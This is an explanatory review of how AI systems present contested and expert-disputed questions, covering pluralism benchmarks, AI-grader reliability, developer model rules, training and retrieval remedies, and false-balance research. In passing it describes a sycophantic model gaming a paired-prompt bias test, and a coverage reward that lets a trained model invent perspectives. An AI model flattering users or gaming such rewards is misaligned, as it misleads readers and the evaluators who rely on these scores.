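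Models with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted to people in a separate study (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). Some answers may seem neutral because they say little. But the comparison included only seven models, so a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance.

A person may also feel poorly represented, and give a low rating, when an answer states their view accurately but then adds a strong objection. Another benchmark avoids this problem by breaking real online discussions into separate claims and checking how many a model's answer includes. With this method, *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that coverage fell when the model had access to the user's own belief.

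### Maximum equal approval

Covering more viewpoints can make an answer less acceptable to the people who already felt represented. Jonathan Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a standard that takes this into account, called maximum equal approval. On a controversial topic, as many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their view, and the percentage should be the same on every side. Stray compares this standard to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

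Stray considered and rejected a simpler standard, that an AI system should never change anyone's political opinions. Developers could train a system to have no effect on opinions, but it would then have to hide good arguments, or even lie, whenever the truth might persuade someone.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a formula and tested it on people. Let s₁ and s₂ be the approval scores that two opposing groups give an answer. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer gets a higher score from one group without getting a lower score from the other. The best answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap |s₁ − s₂|. The frontier is necessary because an answer that both groups dislike equally would also have a gap of zero.

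The study used ten questions on each of 20 divisive US issues. The questions were adapted from Reddit posts and ranged in tone from neutral to angry. Five models answered them normally. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, and a balanced answer that gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs. Each of the 7,434 participants gave their own position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average agreement with "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

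| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, normal | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, normal | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok 4.1, normal | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's normal answers and the balanced answers had equally small gaps, but both sides preferred the balanced ones. A balanced answer was the best of the eight on 12 of the 20 issues. On every issue, at least one answer scored above 0.60 with both sides, so people who disagree about a policy can often approve of the same description of it. But only GPT-5.4 wrote the balanced answers, so other models might do better or worse.

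### The price of adding a perspective

On average, each side's approval was less than 10 per cent lower for the balanced answer than for one that argued that side's case. But conservatives' approval was 26 per cent lower on abortion, and liberals' was 14 per cent lower on moving police funding to social services. The balanced answers always gave each side a paragraph, and the researchers attribute these large drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote "There are not two sides of this coin" about school vouchers.

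Maximum equal approval differs most from OvertonBench in how adding a viewpoint affects the score. In OvertonBench, an added viewpoint can raise an answer's coverage but not lower it, as long as the groups already covered still feel represented. Under maximum equal approval, it may lower the score by annoying people or making the answer longer. In the invented example, adding C would raise coverage from 2/3 to 1, but the 18 experts who hold A or B might approve of the answer less. If C is a serious position, a faithful account should include it even if approval falls.

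Equal approval also ignores how many experts hold each position. The two experts who hold C count as much as the twelve who hold A, so an answer that makes the positions look evenly matched could score well. Stray and colleagues accept this for political values, where they see equal treatment as a form of fairness, and they note that a different formula could account for group size. They chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, and left out factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. They expect people's objections to misleading arguments from the other side to push answers toward the facts, but they have not tested this.

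Someone must also decide which positions an answer should include. Stray and colleagues suggest a rule from voting theory. If an answer has room for k positions and the population has n people, it should include the position of any like-minded group of at least n/k people. With 20 experts and room for three positions, a group needs at least seven members, so only A is guaranteed a place. B is guaranteed one if there is room for four positions, and C only if there is room for ten. For P versus NP, this rule would usually exclude the few theorists who think the two classes are equal, even though they include Donald Knuth. Allocating places by group size may be fair to voters, but a small group of experts can have an argument that the others have not answered.

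For expert disagreements, Stray's original question is probably the most useful part of the idea. Researchers could ask people who hold A, B and C whether the answer states their own position fairly. Unlike coverage and validity, this would directly test whether each position appears in a form its holders accept. It would also separate people's views on how their own position is described from their reactions to seeing a rival position included, which general approval combines.

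### Experts, weight and cruxes

None of these measures uses a survey of experts as its reference. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works published up to October 2026 and found four that tested Overton pluralism against the views of real people. All four used a general population, and none looked separately at a country or a social group. OvertonBench uses questions chosen because people could answer them without specialized knowledge, so they can't be used to test how a model reports a scientific dispute.

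The choice of reference can reverse a result. If half the public believes D, then D belongs in the invented answer only if the reference is public rather than expert opinion. Expert polls already exist for some questions, such as Gasarch's on P versus NP, but they are rare and go out of date.

Few of the measures assess whether an answer conveys how much support each view has. The weighted version of OvertonBench penalizes omitting a common viewpoint more than omitting a rare one, but it doesn't reward an answer for telling readers which viewpoints are common and which are rare. The ratio score in *ConflictScore* counts documents, which is a poor substitute for the number of experts or the strength of their evidence.

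An answer can also report the overall shares correctly but attribute the views to the wrong groups. Suppose ten of the experts are doctors and ten are statisticians. Eight of the doctors and two of the statisticians hold A, and the rest hold B. An answer that swaps the two professions would still correctly report an even split, so its total variation distance would be zero overall but 0.6 within each profession. Wu and Bodhwani use the same numbers to show why researchers should check groups separately. This check matters more for an account of who believes what than for most texts, because readers may trust one profession more on a given point.

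None of these measures scores whether an answer names the cruxes, the facts that would change someone's mind. An answer could list every position in the right proportions and still leave them out. To measure this, researchers could ask a few holders of each position what would change their minds, and check how many of those points the answer includes. This would be slow, and experts may not know what would persuade them. But it would test whether the answer gives readers something they can use when new evidence appears.

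### Checking the AI graders

Most of these measures use a language model to label statements or predict ratings, because having people do it would take too long. Venkit and colleagues needed about 80,000 judgments just on whether a source supported a statement. They had people repeat 100 of these, and the correlation with the model's labels was 0.62. For ratings of how confident an answer sounded, it was 0.72. Neither check covered the labels marking statements as for or against, which determine whether an answer is one-sided.

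A high reported correlation between an AI grader and people can hide a large error. Poole-Dayan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict participants' ratings on the 15 political questions, and report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the models' scores from people and from this AI grader. But they replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time, so the other seven models in each ranking kept their human scores. If the eight predicted scores are ranked against each other, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26, mainly because people ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet seventh and the grader ranked it first. Without that model, the correlation is about 0.68. Developers who chose a model by the grader's scores alone would have picked one that people rated near the bottom. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026)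 already use this kind of grader to score models they have trained to cover more views.

Graders also have trouble with the structure of arguments. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models overestimated the number of viewpoints and misread concessions in debates from the website Kialo and discussions from Reddit. In "critics are right that the drug is expensive, but it works", the writer concedes a point to the critics but still defends the drug. A grader that treats the concession as a separate position will give the text too much credit for coverage.

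A grader first has to decide whether a question is still open, because an answer should list rival positions only if it is. Some graders disagree on this. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) used three OpenAI models to classify what had become of 90 research questions, mostly by whether later work had answered them. GPT-4.1 marked 25 as answered, while GPT-4o marked two and GPT-4 Turbo marked four. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement with GPT-4.1 was 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.20 for GPT-4 Turbo. All three models are old, and newer ones may do better.

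Giving the grader the correct answer helps a lot. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used 45,441 measurements of solar cells to establish the right answers to a set of questions, then had models grade 4,530 responses. When the strongest graders did not have the right answers, their agreement with the truth fell to 0.557 on the same scale. Giving them relevant passages from the literature raised it only to 0.576. Even when a question is unresolved, it is often possible to establish who holds which position. Researchers could give the grader a poll or a checked list of positions so that it doesn't have to rely on its own idea of the debate.

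People still need to check the grader's results, and Wu and Bodhwani recommend this particularly for positions the grader may not know. Checking a random sample may not be enough. If one answer in ten mentions position C, a grader that always marks C as missing will be right 90 per cent of the time. To catch this error, people have to read the answers that do mention C.

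## Rules, prompts and training for contested questions

OpenAI and Anthropic have published rules for how their models should handle contested questions, OpenAI in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution for Claude. Under both, a model should describe the main views on disputed values without taking a side, and answer plainly when the facts are clear. The rules are less helpful when experts dispute the facts. Researchers have also developed prompts, training methods and search systems that might get more of the experts' positions into an answer.

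### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) set different rules for different types of question. On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, a model should emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but it should state clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. It should also answer plainly when there is no valid opposing view. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes rather than call the question complex.

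Under OpenAI's rule for topics with several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones, give the strongest arguments for each, and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". This is close to what a faithful account needs, but a view can be widely accepted with little evidence. For example, the expectation that matrix multiplication has an exponent of 2 was popular but poorly supported, so a model following the rule could have given it either a lot of space or very little. OpenAI's examples don't clarify what to do in such cases, because they concern subjects such as dog adoption, taxes and affirmative action, not disputed scientific findings.

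Neutrality is a default that users can change. If a user asks for the best case for one side, the model should generally write it. OpenAI does not let the model steer users toward an agenda of its own, and it counts selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as steering.

OpenAI revised the spec several times in 2026. An August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). This matters for leading questions, such as the one in Venkit and colleagues' test that asked why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels. On 29 October the company reorganized the spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that one of them, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain of.

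Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that under the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. In the 2025 version, the sample reply to a user who insisted on a side was to flip an imaginary coin, so OpenAI may have loosened the rule. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar overall. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases.

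Anthropic trains Claude using a constitution, published in its current style in January 2026. Under this constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms, and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If asked for its view on the ethics of abortion, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one. Claude should also be able to argue for a position it does not hold in terms that its supporters would recognize and endorse. A faithful account of a disagreement has to present each side in such terms.

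Anthropic wants this reticence mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because of "differing values or genuinely ambiguous evidence". Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally say so, even if some people will not like it, and the constitution explicitly rules out false balance. The ambiguous-evidence criterion covers unresolved expert disagreement more directly than OpenAI's division into factual and moral questions. But Claude must first decide whether the evidence is ambiguous. A model that has settled too early on one origin for COVID-19 will probably treat the evidence as clear. If it then applies the rule, it can give a verdict on a question that is still unresolved.

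### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful, to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". Under the second, ideological neutrality, models should be nonpartisan, and developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for such judgments or can readily see them.

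The clause on uncertainty is a reasonable rule for expert disagreement, but it applies only to "reliable" information, and the order doesn't specify who decides what is reliable. A developer who thinks the evidence from a minority of experts is unreliable could have its model leave their view out and still claim to comply. The order's account of bias is also contested, because many people would call it partisan to name diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma.

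The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models. They must also get basic documents from vendors, such as a summary of the model's training and known limits, and a way for users to report bad answers. The order lets vendors meet the requirement to disclose ideological judgments by sharing material such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations. So far, these requirements are mostly about documentation, and an agency could have every document and still not know whether the model leaves out a serious position.

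### Testing models with opposite prompts

In October 2025 OpenAI published a test of political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions of a question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. A language model then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 showed about 30 per cent less bias than its earlier models. Charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones did.

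OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias. That figure covers answers on all subjects, including recipes and computer code. If only one answer in a thousand concerned politics, up to a tenth of the political answers could have shown signs of bias.

Anthropic published its own test in November 2025, built on 1,350 pairs of prompts across 150 topics. In each pair, one prompt was written from a left-wing perspective and the other from a right-wing one, for example by asking for an essay in favor of each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were equally helpful and equally well argued. It rated Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97 per cent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94, GPT-5 in 89 and Llama 4 in 66. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade the pairs, and its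 grades matched Claude's 92 per cent of the time. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with one another 85 per cent of the time.

Paired prompts are good at revealing double standards. If a model writes three careful paragraphs for one party and a bulleted list for the other, the grader can see the difference without deciding which party is right. But a model can treat two users alike by giving each a one-sided answer, so a sycophantic model that agreed equally warmly with everybody could score very well. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94 per cent of pairs but acknowledged the opposing view in only 28 per cent of its answers. The low second figure is understandable if users asked for one-sided essays.

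Equal treatment is also the wrong standard when experts are not evenly divided. Suppose one user asks why P equals NP and another asks why it doesn't. If a model wrote equally strong answers to both, neither user would learn that most theorists think P does not equal NP. A tester using paired prompts for expert disagreements could instead check whether both users get the same list of positions, with the same weight given to each.

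*SpecEval* (2025), an outside study, tested how well models follow their developers' rules in general. It checked 16 models from six developers against more than 100 behavioral statements from the developers' specifications, using the developers' own models as judges, and found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent. The tested models are now old, but Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted in October 2026 that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new spec.

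### Asking for several answers with probabilities

The cheapest remedy is a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues designed verbalized sampling to counter typicality bias, raters' preference for familiar text. It works as follows:

1. The user asks for several answers at once, say five, with a probability for each.
2. The model writes the list.
3. The user reads all five, or software picks one at random according to the probabilities.

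In one variant, the user asks only for answers below a set probability, such as 10 per cent, to get unusual ones.

The prompt should specify what the probabilities mean. If a model writes "P ≠ NP, 0.9", the number could be the share of theorists who believe it, the confidence of a typical theorist, or the share of texts that assert it. Zhang and colleagues' test with US states checked only the share of texts, which is a poor measure of how many experts believe something.

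This remedy can recover a position that the model has learned but would normally leave out, though it cannot show that anyone holds it. Wu and Bodhwani note that a model can spread its probability over many answers because people really disagree or because the model is uncertain, and the spread looks the same either way. They add that a narrow range of answers can be correct when people agree. A user who wants experts' positions should therefore ask who holds each one and check the names, though this takes away much of the effort saved.

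### A separate model for each community

In 2024, Feng, Sorensen and colleagues proposed a more elaborate remedy called Modular Pluralism. They trained several copies of a small language model, each on texts from a different community, such as left-leaning news or right-leaning posts on Reddit. When a user asks a question, each community model writes a comment on it, and a larger model summarizes the comments in a single answer.

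If the user instead wants one group's perspective, the main model picks the most relevant comment. If the user wants to know how a population divides, the system combines the models' probabilities for each answer. Developers can add a community they have missed by training one more small model, without changing the main one.

For expert disagreement, the communities would be schools of thought. A developer could train one model on papers by economists who favor a minimum wage and another on papers by those who oppose it. Because each model learns from one camp's writing, its comments should be closer to what that camp believes than a single general model's would be. But a community model still generates new text in its camp's style, and it can produce an argument that no member has made. It would also be hard to train a good model for a small camp. The few theorists who think P equals NP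 have probably not written enough, and they are the people an ordinary answer is most likely to omit.

The main model can also drop positions when it writes the final summary. It may reduce six comments to the two that seem most reasonable. Unless someone tells it how many experts belong to each camp, it will have no basis for reporting how much support each one has.

### Rewarding a model for coverage

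In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic tried to give a single small model the same ability. They trained four open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to list several perspectives without being asked.

The researchers began with a collection of social situations, each paired with perspectives that a language model had written and people had reviewed. They removed duplicates and made sure each situation had at least five distinct perspectives, which became the reference list. They also trained a small network to judge whether two sentences express the same perspective. A larger model then wrote 16,000 sample answers, each a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary, and the small language models learned to copy this format.

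The main training used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. For each question, the model wrote a group of answers. Each answer got an advantage of

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

If four answers earn 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so training makes the first answer more likely and the last one less likely. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the reward was roughly

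reward = 1.5 × coverage + 0.3 × uniqueness.

The software measured coverage by comparing the answer with the reference list. Uniqueness is the number of distinct perspectives in the answer divided by the total number it lists. To stop one vague sentence from matching several references, the software accepted a match only if the two sentences were each other's closest match, then removed both from further matching.

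The reward contains no term for validity, so the model isn't penalized for inventing perspectives, as long as each differs from the rest of the answer. Suppose the reference list has ten perspectives. An answer that gives only four of them earns 1.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9. If another answer gives the same four and adds four distinct inventions, its coverage is still 0.4 and its uniqueness is still 1, so it also earns 0.9, although half of its perspectives are made up. An invention may also match a reference by luck, so the model has a slight incentive to guess.

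The researchers then measured how strongly the answers implied each reference perspective, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Asked for several perspectives | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 34.0 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | – | 39.2 | – |
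| Modular Pluralism | – | 39.2 | – |

Training helped much more than a prompt did. The trained 3-billion-parameter model scored 37 per cent higher than GPT-OSS, which is almost seven times its size, and 19 per cent higher than a version of Modular Pluralism that the researchers built with six community models. But only the trained models had learned from the kind of reference list that the test used.

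An adjusted version of OvertonBench, the benchmark based on ratings by Americans, gives a fairer comparison because the models had not trained on it. GPT-5.4 had the highest coverage, 0.441, when asked for several perspectives. The trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, up from 0.337 for the untrained version given a similar request. The training therefore carries over to new questions, but the trained model no longer beats a strong model with a good prompt. An AI grader produced these scores, and such graders have been unreliable at ranking models on this benchmark, so the gap between the top two is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 is better.

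One of the researchers' side experiments illustrates the difference between recovering positions and producing varied text. They retrained the 3-billion-parameter model with coverage and uniqueness weighted equally. On questions with five reference perspectives, the share of distinct perspectives rose from 97.7 to 99.0 per cent, but the coverage score fell from 54.6 to 43.7.

Even the better version recovers perspectives that a language model wrote, not positions collected from experts. Developers could replace the reference lists with positions from expert polls or literature reviews, and penalize positions that appear on no list. But the main training used 12,000 examples, and experts have been surveyed on far fewer questions.

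### Keeping conflicting documents apart

Searching for documents avoids some of these problems, because a position in a document has at least one author. In the usual method, retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages and puts them all into one prompt, and the model writes an answer from them. But the model can blend two incompatible claims or follow whichever passage is longest or most familiar.

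Han Wang and colleagues at the University of North Carolina separated the documents in a 2025 system called MADAM-RAG:

1. The system gives each document to a different copy of the model, which answers the question from that document alone.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, collects the answers and writes a summary with reasons.
3. The first copies read the summary and may defend or revise their answers.
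4. The process repeats until the answers stop changing or a limit is reached, and the aggregator writes the final answer.

Each copy sees only one document in the first step, so a lone dissenting document gets its own answer before the majority can outweigh it. With Llama 3.3 70B, the system improved accuracy by up to 11 percentage points on questions with several valid answers and by up to 16 points when some documents contained false information. The task remains hard, however. On a new test that mixed ambiguity, false information and irrelevant text, the same model with ordinary retrieval got only about a third of the answers exactly right.

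Those tests had known answers, such as the birth years of two people with the same name, and the aggregator was supposed to keep the valid answers and discard the false ones. On an unsettled question, nobody can supply a list of valid answers, and the aggregator may discard a minority position as misinformation. The later rounds add to the risk, because a copy that reads a confident summary may drop an answer that its own document supports. A system for reporting disagreement might do better to save the answers from the first step and require the final text to account for each one.

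Working out why documents conflict also helps. Arie Cattan and colleagues (2025) sorted search results into five kinds: those that agree, complement one another, report conflicting opinions or research results, conflict because some are out of date, or conflict because some are wrong. Each kind calls for a different answer. If a page from September 2026 gives 2.371 as the best known exponent for matrix multiplication and one from December gives 9/4, the model should report the newer figure, not a dispute. If two current medical reviews reach opposite conclusions, it should report both. Cattan and colleagues found that models often chose the wrong kind of answer, and that prompting them to reason about the conflict first helped but left much room for improvement.

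Separating documents seems the remedy most likely to recover positions that experts hold, because a reader can trace each position to its source. It still depends on what the search finds. If the system reads mostly one side, as in the tests by Xiao and colleagues, it will separate several documents that express the same view. Somebody also has to check who wrote each document, because the author may not be an expert.

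### Do wider answers become less useful?

Critics object that covering more positions makes answers longer, vaguer and less useful. A 300-word answer that covers ten positions has 30 words for each, which is barely enough to state the position and too few to explain the reasons or the crux. Someone with a decision to make may prefer an answer that explains two positions well.

Answers can grow too long during training, though wide coverage does not require ever longer text. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* tested training without the reward for uniqueness, and the model's answers kept getting longer after the first 20 training steps. The researchers interpret this as an attempt to raise coverage by writing more, but coverage ended slightly lower than with the reward, at 53.9 against 54.6. With the uniqueness reward, length leveled off, and the trained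 models wrote substantially shorter answers than untrained models that had been asked for several perspectives.

The evidence on vagueness is weaker. A sentence such as "there are many views on this" does not imply any particular perspective, so it would score low on a coverage test. But a model could name ten positions and still be vague about how much support each has, and the test would not detect that vagueness. Prompts for balance are not a reliable fix, since they barely changed the models' scores in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

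To assess usefulness, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rate answers for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. The trained Qwen3-8B averaged 4.73 out of 5, the untrained version 4.37, and GPT-5.4's own answers 4.58. This is some evidence against the objection, and a judge biased toward its own writing would have ranked its own answers first. In Stray and colleagues' study, people on both sides generally approved of short balanced answers. But approval and a model's ratings are both judgments of the text. Someone choosing between two treatments could like an answer and still not know what to ask the doctor.

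## False balance and how readers take reports of disagreement

An answer that includes every position can still mislead readers about how expert opinion is split. Journalists faced this problem long before language models existed, so much of the evidence on how readers respond comes from experiments with news stories and official statements. Writers can make a settled question look open by giving a fringe view equal treatment. They can also leave out a real dispute, which can lead readers to think experts agree.

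### Climate change in four newspapers

The standard example of false balance is *Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004). Boykoff and Boykoff took a random sample of 636 news stories on global warming published between 1988 and 2002 in four leading American newspapers, including the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times. They based their standard for scientific opinion mainly on reports from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. The panel had found that human activity was contributing to the warming.

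They then sorted the 340 relevant stories by how they treated the human contribution:

| Treatment in the story | Share |
|---|---|
| Roughly equal attention to a human contribution and to purely natural causes | 53% |
| Both sides, with more emphasis on the human contribution | 35% |
| Both sides, with more emphasis on doubts about it | 6% |
| Only the human contribution | 6% |

Boykoff and Boykoff thought the second treatment came closest to the science, so they were not asking reporters to leave the doubters out, but they objected to giving them equal attention. In every year from 1990 onward, the share of balanced stories differed significantly from the scientific consensus.

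Reporters seldom have the time or expertise to check a scientific claim, so they quote someone on each side instead. A language model takes the same shortcut when it lists two positions without looking at the support for either. Giving each side equal space also favors the familiar idea, because a new and complicated one takes longer to explain.

The study also looked at how newspapers covered proposals for action, where its standard is more doubtful. Inkstain's *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a blog post, accepted that coverage of the science had a false balance problem but objected that the researchers had confused scientific findings with what people ought to do about them. The objection is fair, because scientists can establish that people are warming the planet, but whether governments should impose mandatory limits also depends on costs and values. A reporter who gives both sides of that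 argument may be doing the job well.

Boykoff and Boykoff measured only what newspapers printed. Researchers had to run experiments to find out whether balanced coverage misleads readers.

### Numbers alone, and numbers with two comments

One remedy is to quote both sides and tell readers how many experts are on each. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested whether this is enough. In three similar experiments, Americans recruited online saw ten unnamed films, five that critics agreed were good and five mediocre ones that divided critics. For each film, a table gave the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. One group saw only the table. Another also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labeled as such. Everyone then estimated each film's overall score on a review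 website, from 0 to 100.

People who read the excerpts separated the good films from the mediocre ones less sharply, even though the excerpts should have made almost no difference, because the table already showed how the critics divided. The effect sizes were 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59, where 1 would mean that the two groups of people differed by a full standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group vary. The largest came from the experiment in which people had to rate each excerpt and so could not skip any.

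Adding the excerpts to the table made only a small difference in points. The average gap between good and mediocre films fell from 35.4 to 34.3 points in the first experiment and from 35.1 to 30.5 in the third. But the third experiment also asked how much the critics had generally agreed with one another, and the excerpts lowered those answers by about 1.1 standard deviations. People could apparently use the numbers for each film and still conclude that critics rarely agree.

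In another experiment, Koehler used real statements from a panel of leading economists. Each of the 393 participants saw one statement and the percentages of economists who agreed, were uncertain or disagreed:

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| Higher taxi prices at busy times benefit consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
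| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants also read a real comment from an economist on each side. Participants rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion, and predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement. The percentages alone determine the second answer, which is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87 per cent, for the carbon tax and about 35 per cent for the minimum wage.

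The comments made the economists seem more divided on the first two statements, where they largely agreed, but had little effect on the other two. This difference accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. The comments also made people distinguish less clearly between questions with enough agreement to guide government policy and those without it.

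Quoting one expert from each side seems to do little harm when experts really are split, given the weak effect on the last two statements. The danger is greatest when the split is lopsided, as it is on whether P equals NP. A reader who sees a quotation from each camp may underestimate the majority's size even if the answer also gives Gasarch's figure of 88 per cent.

The effect was weakest, and not statistically significant, when people predicted how many of 20 further economists would agree. Asking readers how they think the experts divide is a sensible way to test AI answers, but Koehler's results suggest that readers can repeat a number while feeling that the field is more divided than the number implies. A tester should therefore also ask how divided the field seems to them.

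Koehler discusses several possible causes. Readers may not consider that the writer went looking for a dissenter. Seeing two sides may lead them to start from 50–50 and adjust too little, or the clash itself may leave them with a general sense of uncertainty. He did not test these explanations against one another. He also avoided subjects on which people hold strong opinions, and none of his experiments concerned natural science.

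### Telling readers where the evidence lies

In weight-of-evidence reporting, journalists include rival views but also explain which view most of the evidence and expert opinion supports. The BBC's governing body recommended something similar in 2014, after a review criticized some of the BBC's science coverage. Imundo and Rapp tested the approach in three experiments on climate change, published in 2022.

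Reading a contrarian view made people think that experts agreed less, even when the consensus view appeared beside it. The contrarian's expertise made no difference, although Goldman thought a novice could use credentials, among other things, to choose between experts. But when people then read a statement about the weight of the evidence, their perception of the consensus did not fall, and some of their beliefs and perceptions moved closer to the consensus.

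According to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*, the researchers thought journalists who consider it important to include fringe voices could do so without making the consensus look controversial if they also stated the evidence strongly.

This seems more hopeful than Koehler's result, but both can be right. Everyone in his experiments saw the numbers, so he showed that opposing comments reduce what readers learn from the numbers. Readers who get both may still understand expert opinion better than readers who get neither. The statement in the climate experiments also came last, after the contrarian arguments, and described a consensus in words, whereas Koehler's readers had to interpret a table themselves.

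The effect of repetition may be another reason to describe a fringe claim briefly. The Australian National University's *'Fuel to the fire'* describes a study in which more than 90 per cent of participants accepted climate science. Participants rated climate science claims as truer than skeptical ones, but repetition made both kinds seem truer. An answer that repeats a discredited claim before rebutting it could therefore make the claim more believable.

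Imundo and Rapp chose a subject where the evidence clearly favors one side, so they could treat any movement toward the consensus as an improvement. On an open question, the same movement could be a mistake. For example, readers who followed the majority on the exponent of matrix multiplication would have moved toward the wrong answer. A weight-of-evidence statement about an unsettled question should therefore report the number of experts separately from the strength of their evidence. Researchers should judge the statement by how accurately readers understand both.

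### What a reported dispute does to trust

Some communicators leave real disagreement out because they fear that readers will stop trusting science. The evidence gives them some support. Gustafson and Rice (2020), in *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication*, gathered 68 experiments with 38,947 participants and divided uncertainty into four types:

| Type | What a reader might see | Effects in the experiments |
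|---|---|---|
| Deficient | "Much about this remains unknown" | Mixed |
| Technical | "The sea will rise by 7 to 15 cm" | Positive or none |
| Scientific | "This is the best current answer, but it may change" | Mixed, with few studies |
| Consensus | "Experts disagree about this" | Mostly negative or none |

A negative effect meant that people believed a message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. Disagreement among experts was the type of uncertainty most clearly linked to such effects. One possible reason is that people dislike conflict more than vagueness. Another is that a report of disagreement, unlike an error range, shows readers that some experts reject the claim, which is direct evidence against it.

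Gustafson and Rice write that disagreement never had a positive effect, but their list of results includes one apparent exception, a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields in which reporting a dispute made scientific knowledge seem more certain.

The word "negative" can also mislead. The review lists 17 studies in which reported disagreement had negative effects. In seven, the only negative effect listed is that readers felt less certain or thought the experts were less certain. If experts do disagree, those readers have understood the message. Only four of the 17 found a loss of credibility, the effect communicators say they fear.

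The average effect also appears to be small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025) combined 43 articles in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* and estimated the effect of reporting expert disagreement at −0.12 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, if half of readers rated a message above a certain level when it left out the disagreement, about 45 per cent would do so when it included it. Admitting gaps in knowledge raised credibility slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations.

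*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) examined only trust in whoever delivers the message. It combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on that trust; 23 of the studies had individually found no effect. The analysis covers uncertainty in general, so it does not rule out a small loss of trust when the uncertainty comes from expert disputes.

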